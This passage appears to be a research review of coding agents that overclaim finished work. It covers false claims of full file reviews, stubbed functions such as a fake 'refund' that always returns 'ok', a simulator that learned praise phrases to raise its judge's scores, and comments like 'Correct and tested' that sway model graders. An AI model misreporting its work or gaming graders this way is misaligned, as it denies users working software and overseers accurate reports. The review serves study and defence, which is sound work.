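The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4% of them, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a full review and 42.0% for agents that didn't mention the files they hadn't read. Agents that admitted they hadn't read some files missed the most, at 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

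The lenient rule means these rates miss some overclaiming. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent saw less than half of the unique lines, and a claim to have read everything wouldn't be counted as overclaiming. But the researchers made the tasks hard on purpose, using larger sets of connected files with evidence spread across them, because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. The 67.9% applies to demanding reviews, and because it comes from only five tasks, it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

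Delegating to subagents raised the share of files opened but did not make agents more candid about the remaining gaps. Of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete, 83–100% were misleading, depending on the model. These may have been the hardest reviews, so the figures don't show that delegation makes an agent less honest.

OverclaimBench measures file reviews and contains no stubs, so it can't show how often agents admit to leaving them. An unread file resembles a stub in that a required part is missing and the agent presents the work as complete. But the owner or a test can find a stub in the code, while a finished review shows no trace of a skipped file. Agents might therefore admit to stubs more often than to skipped files, or less often if they treat a TODO comment as sufficient notice.

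### When the agent's own records support a wrong claim

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, then tested the results on cases the builders hadn't seen. Agents built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records, including the feedback they received during the work. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of the 42 reports on agents built from scratch and in 3 of the 19 reports on agents that the builders had tried to improve. No report that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. This suggests that such admissions are fairly reliable, but the researchers don't say how many reports included one.

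Nine of the 61 reports, about 15%, were contradicted. That looks low given how poor the work was, and it is well below the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found. The definitions explain some of the difference, because Yang and colleagues also count claims that merely go beyond the evidence. Thin testing probably explains some of it too. Each task had only two practice cases. In 11 of the runs from scratch, the agent scored at least 90 on them, but those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. An agent that reported success after scoring 90 was wrong, but nothing in its records showed this. Comparing a report with the agent's records therefore can't catch every false claim of completion.

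Some of the false reports came from the software that the builders delivered. In a third kind of task, builders added features to existing agents, and 13 of the 33 deliveries reported results that their own logs or saved data contradicted. One delivery, which had to document the impact of code changes, left four of its five required output categories empty in every hidden case and still declared the run complete. The `refund` function that always returns "ok" has the same fault on a smaller scale. Because the false report is part of the program, customers will keep receiving it long after the agent has finished its work.

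### Anthropic's honesty tests for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports perfect scores on two honesty tests. One checks whether the model uncritically reports flawed results when it analyses a dataset with existing code. Either the data has an obvious flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandles the data, for example by replacing broken measurements with zero. Opus 5 identified the problem every time, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5.

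In the test for lazy investigation, the model must find out why a job on a computer cluster is failing. The evidence is confusing, and a careless investigator would take a healthy machine out of service, but the correct decision is always to leave it alone. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem. A model can also do well by being reluctant to act, which Anthropic says is why the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5.

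Neither test measures whether the model admits to gaps in its own work. In the first, the fault is in data or code that someone else supplied, and the second tests a decision about a machine. Anthropic's broader behavioural audit comes closer, because its measures include false completion claims and failure to disclose lazy behaviour. In about 3,200 simulated sessions per model, an investigator model tries to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic reports large gains for Opus 5 on disclosure, and says the model misled users about as often as recent Claude models or less. Because the sessions focus on unusual situations, the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and don't show how often a user will receive a false report.

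The card also describes problems that the two tests don't cover. Outside users of early versions said that the model sometimes did less than they had asked. A review of its training found answers, mostly in mathematics, that claimed reasoning or validation steps the model hadn't carried out. It also found cases in which the model attributed a visible defect to its environment and reported the task as done. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the assessment, and Mythos 5's review included a warning that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

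The OverclaimBench results fit this mixed picture, in which a model can be very good at finding faults in other people's work and still misreport how much it has done itself. Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models, but in 36 of 100 runs it still claimed to have done a full review when it hadn't.

### Checking claims against the records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report before anyone relies on it. The program picks out the verifiable claims, compares each with the record of the work, and returns a judgement with the evidence. It uses the categories from the earlier analysis to guide what it looks for, such as a test result from an older version of the code. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

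They compared the two on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The baseline missed about 40 of every 100 unfaithful claims, and FaithDetector missed about 13. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. Of the two, only FaithDetector caught this. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

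Some of the 12.64-point gain may come from FaithDetector's procedure, which was more structured than the baseline's one-line request, and not from the categories. The human annotations used as the answer key may share some of the detector's errors. All the reports came from the same collection of public sessions that the researchers used to develop the categories, so the detector may do worse on private projects.

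Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against such a detector might learn to evade it. An agent can also avoid false claims by claiming very little. The researchers therefore propose scoring reports separately from the work, and testing the scoring method on three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. Without a penalty for hedging too much, an agent could pass every check by reporting only that it had edited some files, and the shop owner still wouldn't know about the mock.

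## Why human reviewers accept stubbed implementations

An inaccurate work report does less harm if somebody reads the code before merging it. In a pull request, a reviewer usually sees a summary, the results of automated checks and a diff of every changed file. A stub may not look like a mistake in any of them.

### A refund stub in a pull request

Suppose an agent has built the shop's refund feature and opened a pull request that changes 900 lines in 24 files. Most of the change is sound. It includes a refund form, a page of recent refunds, a new database table and some tests. One file contains the function that should pay the customer:

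```diff
+def refund(order_id, amount):
+    """Refund a customer through the payment provider."""
+    if amount <= 0:
+        raise RefundError("amount not refundable")
+    log.info("refund of %s for order %s", amount, order_id)
+    return {"status": "ok", "refund_id": f"rf_{order_id}"}
```

Like the earlier stub that generated a fake receipt number, the function confirms a refund without checking the balance, calling the provider or recording the refund.

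| Where the reviewer looks | What they see | What could reveal the stub |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Adds refunds through the payment provider, with tests" | Nothing, unless the reviewer asks for proof of a refund |
| Automated checks | All passed | No test tries a refund above the balance |
| `refund` in the diff | A clear name, a description, a check and a result | No line uses `payments` or `db` |
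| Code that calls `refund` | The form shows "Refund sent" if the status is "ok" | Nothing, because this code is correct |
| The running program | "Refund sent" | The provider's practice account shows no refund |

The only direct evidence that the refund function is a stub is in six lines of the 900-line diff, where the necessary calls are missing. A reviewer in a hurry may overlook this and take the function's name and description as an account of what it does. The surest test is to run a refund and check the provider's account, which means leaving the pull request.

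### Why missing code is hard to see in a diff

If the agent had instead written the whole function but reversed one comparison, the function would have rejected refunds below the balance and allowed refunds above it. A careful reviewer could find this error by reading one line, since everything they need is on the screen.

To notice that the balance check is missing, the reviewer has to know that the shop requires one and see that no line in the diff performs it. They also have to rule out a safeguard elsewhere, since the form might check the balance or the database might reject the refund. A reviewer who sees no check in the diff can reasonably assume that it's in code the agent didn't touch.

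Partial reading also makes a missing check harder to detect than a wrong line. Someone who reads 600 of 900 lines has a two-in-three chance of reaching a wrong line, if it is equally likely to be anywhere. But they can't tell whether a check they haven't seen is in the other 300 lines.

Reviewers can notice missing code more easily when the agent deleted it, because the diff shows every removed line but not the code the agent never wrote.

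*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports two further difficulties that programmers described in a sample of blog posts and Reddit threads. First, agents' code looks polished, which leads reviewers to relax. As one programmer put it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." Second, no person worked out the design, so the reviewer must reconstruct what the code was meant to do. This is a particular problem with stubs, because a reviewer who doesn't know to expect a step won't notice that it's missing.

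Some programmers instead report that they distrust agents' code and therefore read it more closely, and one treats every line "like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues present all of this as a theory for others to test. Their sources are opinions, some of which language models may have written. A search found no study that compares how often reviewers catch missing code and wrong code in diffs, so the explanation here is based on reasoning.

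### Approvals rise with experience

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the early and late reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
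|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22% from one end of the range to the other. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

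Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that approvals rose everywhere during 2025 for reasons unrelated to experience. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of them, while the effect of the date averaged close to zero. This evidence is useful but imperfect, because date and experience increase together, and the model can separate their effects only where someone reviewed in bursts or took breaks.

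Later pull requests might also have been easier to review. This is less likely because their median size didn't fall, though a change can be simpler without being shorter.

Reviewers became more lenient towards agents but not towards people. The researchers compared reviews of agents' pull requests with 11,415 reviews of pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

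The remaining alternative explanation for the rise in approvals is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The researchers still favour habituation, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. They think a reviewer with good reason to trust agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

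That argument depends on comments being a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also comment less and approve more. The median wait from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects longer queues and is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading.

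The results for individual agents are also inconclusive. Approvals rose by 9.1 points for GitHub's Copilot, clearly more than chance would produce, but the changes for Devin (+3.8), Codex (+1.8) and Cursor (−1.4) could all be due to chance.

### Who reads an agent's pull request

Habituation matters only if someone reviews the change. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed the history of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had merged work from both agents and people. The table shows who reviewed the merged pull requests, averaged over projects.

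| Human reviewers | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "the author" means the developer who started the agent. By this definition, 74.6% of agents' changes were merged without a second person looking at them, compared with 52.0% of people's changes. If the agent is instead treated as the author and the developer as its reviewer, someone other than the author looked at 65.5% of agents' changes and 48.0% of people's.

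A developer who asked an agent to implement refunds is well placed to notice a stub, because they know better than anyone what the function should do. But they have probably also read the agent's message that refunds work, which may make them less likely to check.

Agents' changes also received less discussion, with 50.2% getting no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's changes. Projects merged agents' changes sooner too, after a median of two to three hours in early 2026, compared with about eight hours for people's changes.

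Across all projects pooled together, the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for people's changes. The 34.5% in the table is higher because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the decline in unreviewed changes with the weakening scrutiny that Yu and colleagues found. Both results can hold, because a project may review more of its agents' changes while each reviewer reads less carefully. Yu and colleagues' habituation data also end before most of the improvement.

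In projects that merged some changes without review, agents' changes went unreviewed in 25% of cases for bug fixes, 41% for restructured code and 69% for tests. If an agent uses a separate pull request to add a test that mocks the missing `check_balance`, that is the kind of change people most often merge without review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most pull requests from agents received no review, and that other agents wrote most of the reviews there were. When people took part, they often told the agent what to do next and didn't assess the code themselves.

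*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 pull requests from agents, all accepted by August 2025. Only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments. In about 93%, the developer who had given the agent the task also merged the result. Less experienced contributors merged 19.1% of these changes without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers.

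The same study reports that developers accepted 74.1% of the changes without modifying them. This number is uncertain because the paper also mentions 4,339 accepted pull requests that developers modified, which would put the unmodified share nearer 36%. Developers may still have read the code they left unmodified, since complete and correct code needs no changes.

### Approvals at a fintech startup

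Public records show who approved a change but not what that person read. Manji (2026) could look beyond those records in *Who Approved This?* because he is the technical lead of the company he studied, Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Its team of three merged 786 pull requests between July and October 2026, at least 657 of which involved agents.

From late September, a rule required someone other than the author to approve each of the team's changes. Reviewers requested changes on 18 of the next 344 pull requests (5.2%), up from 12 of the previous 442 (2.7%). The increase doesn't show that reviewers became stricter, because most merges before the rule had no approval from a second account, so fewer changes had a reviewer who could object. Manji also points out that the rate doesn't measure how closely anyone read the changes.

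An approval didn't even show that a person had made the decision. From 3 October, 71 of 263 merges into the main program (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which.

One of the team's two engineers said of reviewing, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft a review, then checks whether their findings are valid. Manji notes that someone who works this way may share the agents' blind spots. If the agents overlook the `refund` stub, the engineer has no finding about it to check.

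Both engineers said that review made a difference when they tested the change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values, and that reading the diff alone added little. In one case, an engineer ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed.

A reviewer can also notice a gap and still approve the change. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and the team merged both changes without the fix. Similarly, a reviewer might approve the refund feature with the comment "fine once the real provider is connected", and the platform would allow the merge immediately.

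### What developers say they check

Developers describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. In a June 2026 survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, 55.5% said they always verify AI-generated code before using it, and 34.3% said they often do (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*).

Their other answers are less reassuring. Asked about their methods, 78.1% said they review the code by hand, but only 46.0% run automated tests and 32.8% have a colleague review it. In the same question, 10.2% chose "rarely validate", although only 3.6% had said they rarely or never verify. Nearly half (47.4%) had seen code review quality decline with AI use, and 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing. One respondent admitted submitting unreviewed code because of a deadline. Another developer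 had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and still hadn't looked at every file after two weeks of review.

The survey answers and the GitHub data can be partly reconciled. A developer who reads the code and tries the program before opening a pull request leaves no comment, so some of the 50.2% of agents' changes that had no comments may have been checked carefully. That would fit the large share of changes that only the author reviewed. The survey and the GitHub studies also cover different people and projects.

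"Verify" can also mean several things. One developer might enter $40 in the refund form and see "Refund sent", while another skims the diff and sees that the checks passed. Both have verified the code in an ordinary sense, but neither would find the stub. The survey covered how often people verify and which methods they use, but it couldn't measure how thorough they are or what they miss. People tend to describe their own habits favourably, which may explain why so many respondents call themselves careful while reporting that review in general has got worse.

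In follow-up interviews, all 20 participants recalled an AI tool making changes they hadn't asked for, and 12 said they had removed or corrected such changes. Unrequested code appears in a diff, so a reviewer can at least see it. The interviewers asked about extra changes but not about missing ones, so the interviews don't show whether the same developers notice gaps as easily.

### Evidence that reviewers catch gaps

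Reviewers do sometimes ask for missing functionality. Cynthia and colleagues sorted a sample of 340 review comments on agents' accepted changes by topic. Functional problems accounted for 24.9% of comments from core developers and 18.3% of those from less experienced contributors. This category includes missing features, but also wrong logic, poor handling of invalid input and faulty connections to other software, so the share for missing features alone must be lower. More than half of the comments from both groups concerned maintainability, such as the code's organisation or documentation.

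The sample came only from accepted pull requests. If a reviewer closed a pull request because `refund` did nothing, their comment wouldn't be in the data. The study may therefore miss some of the clearest cases of reviewers catching stubs.

Some reviewers also spend more time on agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers read more closely, that the code had more faults, or that the agent needed several attempts to fix each one. In all of these cases, the reviewers at least found something to object to. The figure covers only changes that somebody reviewed, so many others could have gone unreviewed.

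Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries suggests when reviewers are willing to make this effort. Respondents were open to agents' pull requests, but wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond passing checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. The researchers add that even an incomplete change can be reviewable if its author explains the intent and is open about uncertainties. A pull request that says the payment provider is still a mock would meet that standard better than the polished one in the example. The survey recorded stated preferences, though, not how respondents actually reviewed code.

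### The missing experiment

None of these studies counted the stubs that reviewers let through. The approval and comment rates show how people respond to agents' changes in general, but the researchers didn't know which changes were incomplete. A search found no experiment in which researchers planted stubs in pull requests and recorded how many of the stubs human reviewers caught. The link between reduced scrutiny and missed stubs is therefore an inference. It is plausible because nobody can catch a stub in a function they haven't read, but it gives no estimate of how many stubs get through or how many a careful reader would find.

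Such an experiment could be simple. Researchers could prepare three versions of the refund pull request: one with the stub, one with the reversed comparison, and one that is complete and correct. Each reviewer would see one version, chosen at random, along with the shop owner's original request. Comparing detection rates for the first two would show how much harder missing code is to spot than wrong code, and the third would show how often reviewers raise false alarms. To test habituation, half of the reviewers could first review twenty sound pull requests from the same agent.

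## Why language-model graders accept stubbed implementations

A team without time to read every pull request can ask another language model to judge it, and benchmark designers and AI companies use model graders to score work in bulk. Most graders judge code only by reading it, and the wording around the code can change the verdict, although a grader doesn't skim or get tired, which should help it notice a stub in a long diff.

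### What a model grader receives

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of model graders in software engineering, 27 of which graded generated code. They define a grader as a function:

Grader(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of judgement, such as scoring one item or comparing two. C stands for the criteria, X for the item, and R for an optional reference, such as a correct solution. The grader returns a result Y, and sometimes an explanation E and feedback F. This definition doesn't require the grader to run the code.

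*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The prompt contains a description of the function, its signature and a candidate implementation. One version asks for a rating of 0 (wrong) or 1 (correct) and a reason. In the version that worked best, the model first reasons step by step about the candidate, then a second prompt includes that reasoning and asks for a yes or no. The verdict is therefore text that the model predicts from what it has read, including its own reasoning.

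Some graders receive more than this. A review bot gets the diff and may search the rest of the project, and a grader of agents may get the session record, including the agent's own report.

### The refund stub with a reassuring comment

Suppose the description lists the shop's three requirements for `refund`. The candidate is the familiar stub with a new comment:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
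    # Correct and tested. The order service checks the balance,
    # sends the payment and records it when this returns "ok".
    if amount <= 0:
        raise RefundError("amount not refundable")
    return {"status": "ok", "refund_id": f"rf_{order_id}"}
```

| Requirement | What the grader finds without the comment | What it finds with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | No line reads a balance | A claim that the order service does it |
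| Pay the customer | No call to the provider | A claim that the order service does it |
| Record the refund | No call to the database | A claim that the order service does it |

A grader that checks the requirements one at a time has good reason to answer 0 if the comment is absent. The comment adds a claim about code that isn't in the prompt, and the grader has to judge whether that claim is true. The shop has no such order service, but nothing in the prompt contradicts the comment. If the grader's reasoning repeats the claim as fact, the second prompt, used to get the verdict, will include the false claim.

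"Correct and tested" in the comment is an unsupported assurance, and the rest of the comment explains why steps are missing. Researchers have measured the effect of such assurances.

### Comments and names that change the score

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether graders change their verdicts when the code's behaviour stays the same. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed all the original comments and then made six altered versions of every program:

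- a comment reading "correct code";
- a comment suggesting that an expert wrote the program;
- a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it;
- comments that misdescribe what the program does;
- variable names replaced by 24 random letters;
- an extra function that the program never calls.

None of these changes affects what the program does, so a reliable grader would give every version the same verdict. The table shows how often four graders accepted the incorrect Python programs, calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

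| Grader | Unaltered | "Correct code" comment | Random variable names | Misdescribing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 23.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% | 7.0% |

A two-word comment raised the graders' acceptance of wrong programs by 12 to 25 percentage points. It also led them to accept more correct programs, as a lower pass mark would, so overall accuracy changed by less than five points. The comment is still a problem for anyone who uses a grader to keep stubs out, because more wrong programs get through.

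Comments that misdescribed the program had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. The graders evidently compared the comments with the task and marked the program down when the two didn't match. A stub's description usually matches the task, since "Refund a customer through the payment provider" is what the owner requested. The same comparison could therefore raise a stub's score, although Moon and colleagues didn't test comments that match the task above code that does something else.

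Expert comments had a weak effect, and one unused function had no consistent effect. But Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 36.5% of wrong Python programs with no unused functions and 55.1% with six. The programs with six were also several times longer, so the effect may be due to length alone. Either way, a stub among a lot of irrelevant code may be more likely to pass.

The wrong programs in this study were real attempts that failed on some inputs. A function with no logic should be easier to reject, so the acceptance rates can't be applied directly to stubs. The study also used graders from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to such comments.

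### Planted faults and natural mistakes

Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, written by people or by the same models, and compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. In Java, it accepted 72% of the methods that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python, it accepted 46% of the functions that passed and 35% of those that failed. If 20 of 100 Java methods were wrong, a grader would, at these rates, accept 10 of them and reject about 22 of the 80 correct ones.

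To test whether correct verdicts reflected an understanding of the code, the researchers selected 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. An automatic tool broke a copy of each by changing a small piece of the code. The researchers also made a second copy of each that looked different but behaved the same, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or renaming a variable. The two models then judged the copies.

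| Judge and language | Broken copies rejected | Equivalent copies accepted | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | at least 88% | 79% | 67–79% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 97% | 64% | 61–64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | at least 88% | 54% | 42–54% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | at least 88% | 46% | 34–46% |

The last column is a range calculated from the other two, because the study doesn't report how often a judge was right about both copies of the same function. Both models rejected most of the broken copies, but they also rejected many correct ones that looked different. Some of their apparent skill at finding faults may therefore come from a tendency to reject any altered code.

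GPT-4-turbo's results on broken copies also look much better than its 50% on Java methods that failed their tests. This is probably because the tool inserts a fault, such as a reversed comparison, into otherwise sound code, where it stands out. A model that misunderstands a task may instead write code that is consistent throughout but wrong. The `refund` stub is closer to the second case because its fault is missing code rather than a wrong line.

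The researchers read a sample of the wrong functions that the eight models had accepted. In 37% of cases the judge failed to detect faulty behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly asked for. In another 32% it lacked the information that the function needed some other part of the program, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The stub with the claim that an order service will send the payment would exploit the second weakness.

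Crupi and colleagues also report that judges overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods. But the researchers had kept only human solutions that passed the tests, so judges could err on them only by rejecting correct code. Many of the models' solutions failed, so judges could also err by accepting incorrect code. The comparison therefore can't show that judges prefer code because a model wrote it.

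### Confident reports of success

Graders of agents often read the conversation as well as the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, where a program checks the final state of the database. In a typical failure, an agent says it has refunded $686 to a customer's card, but the database has no record of the refund. Of 1,730 failed tasks, 616 (35.6%) ended with a false claim of success.

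Five models then judged whether the agent had completed the task, using about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the best judge and the worst, which did little better than guessing.

| What the judge had | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
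|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| The conversation without the agent's closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| Instructions to check five criteria | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| Instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
| Only the user's requests and the tools' outputs | 0.605 | 0.545 |
| The official task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 |

No judge scored higher than 0.64 under any condition, and none of the changes made a judge close to reliable. Removing the agent's closing message helped the best judge more than giving it a checklist did. Each figure is based on only about 200 conversations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

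Advani attributes the judges' errors to the agents' confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave conversations failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent ended by claiming success than when it admitted defeat. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Better evidence comes from a small test in which Advani rewrote only the agents' admissions in a confident style. About 20–25% of the verdicts flipped.

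The study repeats the experiment on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where judges saw only the agents' calls to the apps. The judges' best AUROC there was 0.54. But all 200 AppWorld cases were failures, half with a false claim of success and half with an admission of failure, so a perfect judge would have rejected every one and scored about 0.5. This part of the study therefore can't show how often judges accept false successes.

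Advani's main results concern customer service, and the paper leaves open whether they extend to open-ended programming. A code grader sees the agent's closing message only if it is given the pull request's summary or the whole session, rather than the function alone.

### A simulator that learned to praise itself

A model can learn to produce reassuring text if a grader rewards it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to simulate the environments that agents work in by predicting what a real terminal, website or phone would return for a given command. During reinforcement learning, a model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

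The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. These additions raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The paper doesn't report how much the scores rose or how often this happened.

The team made three changes. It based some of the reward on programs that checked predictions against fixed rules. It wrote the judge's prompt to require exact matches for content with only one right answer, so praise there earned nothing. It also had the software send the judge only the prediction, without the simulator's reasoning. But the rule checks made up only a tenth of the combined reward. If that weight applied to each prediction, one that failed its check but got full marks from the judge would still earn 22.5 of 25 points.

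This was a simulator and not a coding agent, but the phrase it inserted has the same purpose as the stub's "Correct and tested". Yang and colleagues cite tests on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo in which a fixed, persuasive answer containing no information about the task won less than 1% of the time, although more structured attacks did better. An empty function labelled "correct" is similarly unlikely to pass. A stub with a plausible signature, an input check and a well-formed receipt number gives the grader more to approve of.

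### Review bots on GitHub

Review bots have more information than the judges in these experiments. CodeRabbit, a widely installed bot, examines the structure of the whole project, runs more than 25 automatic code checkers and can search the web before it comments on a pull request. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 of its comments, each with a developer's reply, from 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025 for *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*

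Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. A language model assigned most of these labels, after the researchers had compared its labels with their own on a sample to check agreement. The table gives the reasons for the 17,500 rejections.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
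| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

False alarms therefore made up about a quarter of the comments in the study. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point per month, so the bot seems to have improved. But the study includes only comments that received a reply, roughly 9% of the bot's comments in these projects. It leaves out developers who fixed a problem or ignored a comment without replying.

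The second row matters most for stubs. Developers often rejected valid comments because the code was a prototype, a temporary workaround or a test mock. One rejected a suggestion to handle errors, explaining, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." If the bot pointed out that `refund` never calls the provider, a developer could give the same answer, and it might be true. The bot can find a gap without being able to tell whether it was intentional.

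Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hide them. The best model reached an F1 score of 76%. But 42% of the rejected comments were valid, so such a filter might learn to hide warnings about mocks and placeholders, including ones developers didn't mean to ship.

The study measures how developers responded to the bot's comments and doesn't count the defects the bot missed, so it can't show how often a review bot approves a stub. It does suggest that developers who have dismissed many false alarms may also dismiss a correct warning.

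### Do better-equipped graders solve the problem?

People who use model graders can object that these experiments handicapped the graders by not giving them a checklist, the full record of the work or the ability to run code. The evidence that each of these helps is mixed.

Generic checklists did little to improve scores in Advani's customer-service tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with and without one, GPT-4o gained 0.006, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.573 to 0.517. A checklist that lists the requirements of `refund` and has the grader cite the line that meets each one would be more demanding, but the study didn't test anything like that on code.

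Access to the full record didn't help much by itself either, since those judges already had the whole conversation, including the tool outputs. More specific guidance can help a newer model, as it did in Yang and colleagues' detector for unfaithful reports. But that detector checks claims, so it has no claim to check for a stub that the agent never mentions.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before it scored the Python programs. It then accepted 37.0% of wrong programs with the "correct code" comment, down from 48.2%. But its acceptance of unaltered correct programs also fell, from 79.7% to 63.8%, and its average accuracy on unaltered programs dropped from 71.6% to 66.75%. The grader never ran its tests and only predicted their results.

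None of these studies measured a grader that runs the code. Running it should expose many stubs, but only if the tests require the missing behaviour. While checking their benchmark, Crupi and colleagues found that stubs passed the tests for 26 of the 210 Java problems with a working reference solution. An empty function body passed for 9 of them, and a function that only returned a default value, such as `null` or 0, passed for the other 17. In Python, stubs passed for one of 191 problems.

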